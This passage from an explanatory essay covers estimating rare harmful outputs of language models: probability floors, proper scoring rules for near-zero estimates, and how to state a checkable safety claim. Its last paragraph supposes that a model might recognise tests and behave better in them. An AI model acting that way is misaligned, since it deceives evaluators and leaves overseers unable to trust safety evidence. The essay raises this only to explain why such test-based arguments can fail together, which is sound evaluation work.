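although the model can give only one answer and the total can't exceed 1. At most a million passwords can have a probability of one in a million or more. Ord and colleagues make a related point, which they credit to Yudkowsky, that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. The draw might be rigged, but that possibility gives a particular ticket holder no reason to expect to win.

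The chance that an argument is flawed can noticeably raise the probability of a class of outputs while barely affecting most outputs in it. Suppose an engineer argues that a model will practically never answer a billing question with a random-looking password. As before, there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the model does so once in 10,000 answers. The probability that an answer is any such password is then about $10^{-6}$. Divided among all the possible passwords, this averages about $3 \times 10^{-46}$ each. The engineer can therefore reasonably worry about the class but ignore any password picked at random from it.

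The average doesn't apply to a string that a flaw would favour, such as the password that Claude Opus 4.6 gave Irregular in 18 of 50 requests. Treating all strings as equally likely underestimated that password's probability by about 30 orders of magnitude, but at most two strings could each make up more than a third of the answers.

A real customer's password is another special case, because a leak could put it in the training data or the prompt. If the chance of a leak is one in a million, and the model would then reveal the password once in a thousand answers, the probability that a given answer reveals it is $10^{-9}$, far more than the $3 \times 10^{-40}$ from counting the possible passwords. This higher probability doesn't break the limit on the total, because "this customer's password" could refer to any of the possible strings, and each one accounts for only a tiny share of the $10^{-9}$.

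Giving each class of outputs a minimum probability, or floor, can make sense when the list of classes is short. If a thousand classes that don't overlap each have a floor of one in a million, they use up only 0.1% of the total probability. But an assessor who splits "insults" into 10,000 narrower classes has to divide the original floor among them. Otherwise, the floor for insults as a whole would be 10,000 times higher merely because the list is longer.

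### Scoring an estimate close to zero

To compare ways of estimating tiny probabilities, researchers need outputs with known rates and a rule for how much each error costs. Ordinary squared error is no use, because it treats estimates of $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-100}$ as practically identical. Wu and Hilton instead used a loss based on the Itakura–Saito divergence, a measure from speech processing. If $p$ is the true rate and $\hat p$ the estimate, the loss is

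$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

A perfect estimate has a penalty of zero. An estimate a hundred times too low has a penalty of $100 - 4.6 - 1$, or about 94, while one a hundred times too high has a penalty of only about 3.6. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty if the output ever occurs. To keep the penalties finite, Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate $x$ with $ax^c + b$, using the true rates to help choose the constants. Adding $b$ raises any zeros slightly.

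This loss is a proper scoring rule, so giving an honest estimate minimizes the expected loss. For someone unsure of the rate, the best estimate is the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities. For the engineer with the three-part derivation, that average is $10^{-6}$, and stating it has an expected loss of about 27. Stating $10^{-18}$ instead would have an expected loss of about a trillion, because there is a 1% chance that it is too low by a factor of $10^{14}$.

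If we measure errors in orders of magnitude, scoring the engineer by the squared difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the truth, the engineer's best answer is about $1.4 \times 10^{-18}$. This score seems natural for such small numbers, but it isn't proper, and here it rewards the engineer for almost completely ignoring the chance of a flaw.

Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate:

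$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The integral adds up the cost of moving from the true rate to the estimate. A higher $\alpha$ makes the part of the scale near zero more expensive. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the cost of reaching zero finite. The factor in front makes the same relative error cost about the same for common and rare outputs. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the Itakura–Saito loss, and with $\alpha = 1.5$ it treats errors in both directions about equally. With the values of $\varepsilon$ that Parulekar and Liu used, these are the costs for an output with a true rate of $10^{-9}$:

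| Estimate | Itakura–Saito | New loss, $\alpha = 2$ | New loss, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 3.6 | 16 |
| 100 times too low | 94 | 91 | 13.5 |
| Zero | Infinite | About 3,000 | 30 |

Which method does best depends on $\alpha$. Multilevel splitting generally did best when $\alpha = 1.5$, but quadratic logit decomposition beat it when $\alpha = 2$, which penalizes overestimates only lightly. Giving the rarest outputs extra weight narrowed quadratic logit decomposition's lead, since it overestimates those outputs the most, but didn't reverse the order.

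The right choice depends on what the estimate is for. Missing a real danger may be far worse than a false alarm if the output could kill someone, but a team that investigates every high estimate of a harmless oddity will waste its time. Whoever compares the methods should decide how serious each kind of error is before seeing the results, since otherwise they can pick the score that favours the method they already like. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence that needs combining with other checks, and warn that the estimates don't certify a model as safe.

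### What a defensible claim states

"It will never mock a grieving customer" leaves out nearly everything someone would need to check it. A more defensible version for an imaginary customer-service model might contain the following:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Output class | Replies to bereaved customers that a specified judge program marks as mocking |
| Input distribution | Messages like last month's real ones that mention a death |
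| Decoder | Temperature 0.7, top-p sampling at 0.95, one reply per message |
| Clean tests | 100,000, with a judge that caught 95% of planted examples |
| Estimation method | Importance sampling with a ruder variant of the model, which gave a rate of one in 100 million |
| Prior and its grounds | A 5% chance that the estimate is badly wrong, because the method missed one in 20 faults that engineers planted in similar models |

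By the rule of three, the clean tests alone bound the rate at about 0.003%, which would allow up to 32 mocking replies in the next million. The importance-sampling estimate suggests only a 1% chance of even one. A flaw in that estimate might involve a rate too low for the tests to detect, so a cautious assessor leaves its probability at 5% and assumes that such a flaw would produce at least one mocking reply. The chance of at least one is then

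$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \approx 6\%.$$

The assessor can claim about 94% confidence that the output will not appear in a million replies. The claim must include the number of replies, because even the favourable estimate predicts about ten occurrences in a billion. The claim no longer holds if the developer retrains the model or changes the decoder.

Developers' published claims are usually much broader. For example, Anthropic's 2026 risk report judges that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in its models. Like the prior in the table, this judgement has stated grounds. But "very unlikely" could mean one in 20 or one in 10,000, and the claim is about what a model is like, so it doesn't give a rate for any particular output.

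Having several arguments for "never" helps only if they can fail separately. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for combining several arguments, each of which covers the case where the previous one fails. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But suppose there is a 5% chance that a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, which would undermine both arguments. The chance that both are wrong is then at least 5%, and adding a third argument based on the same kind of tests wouldn't lower that minimum.
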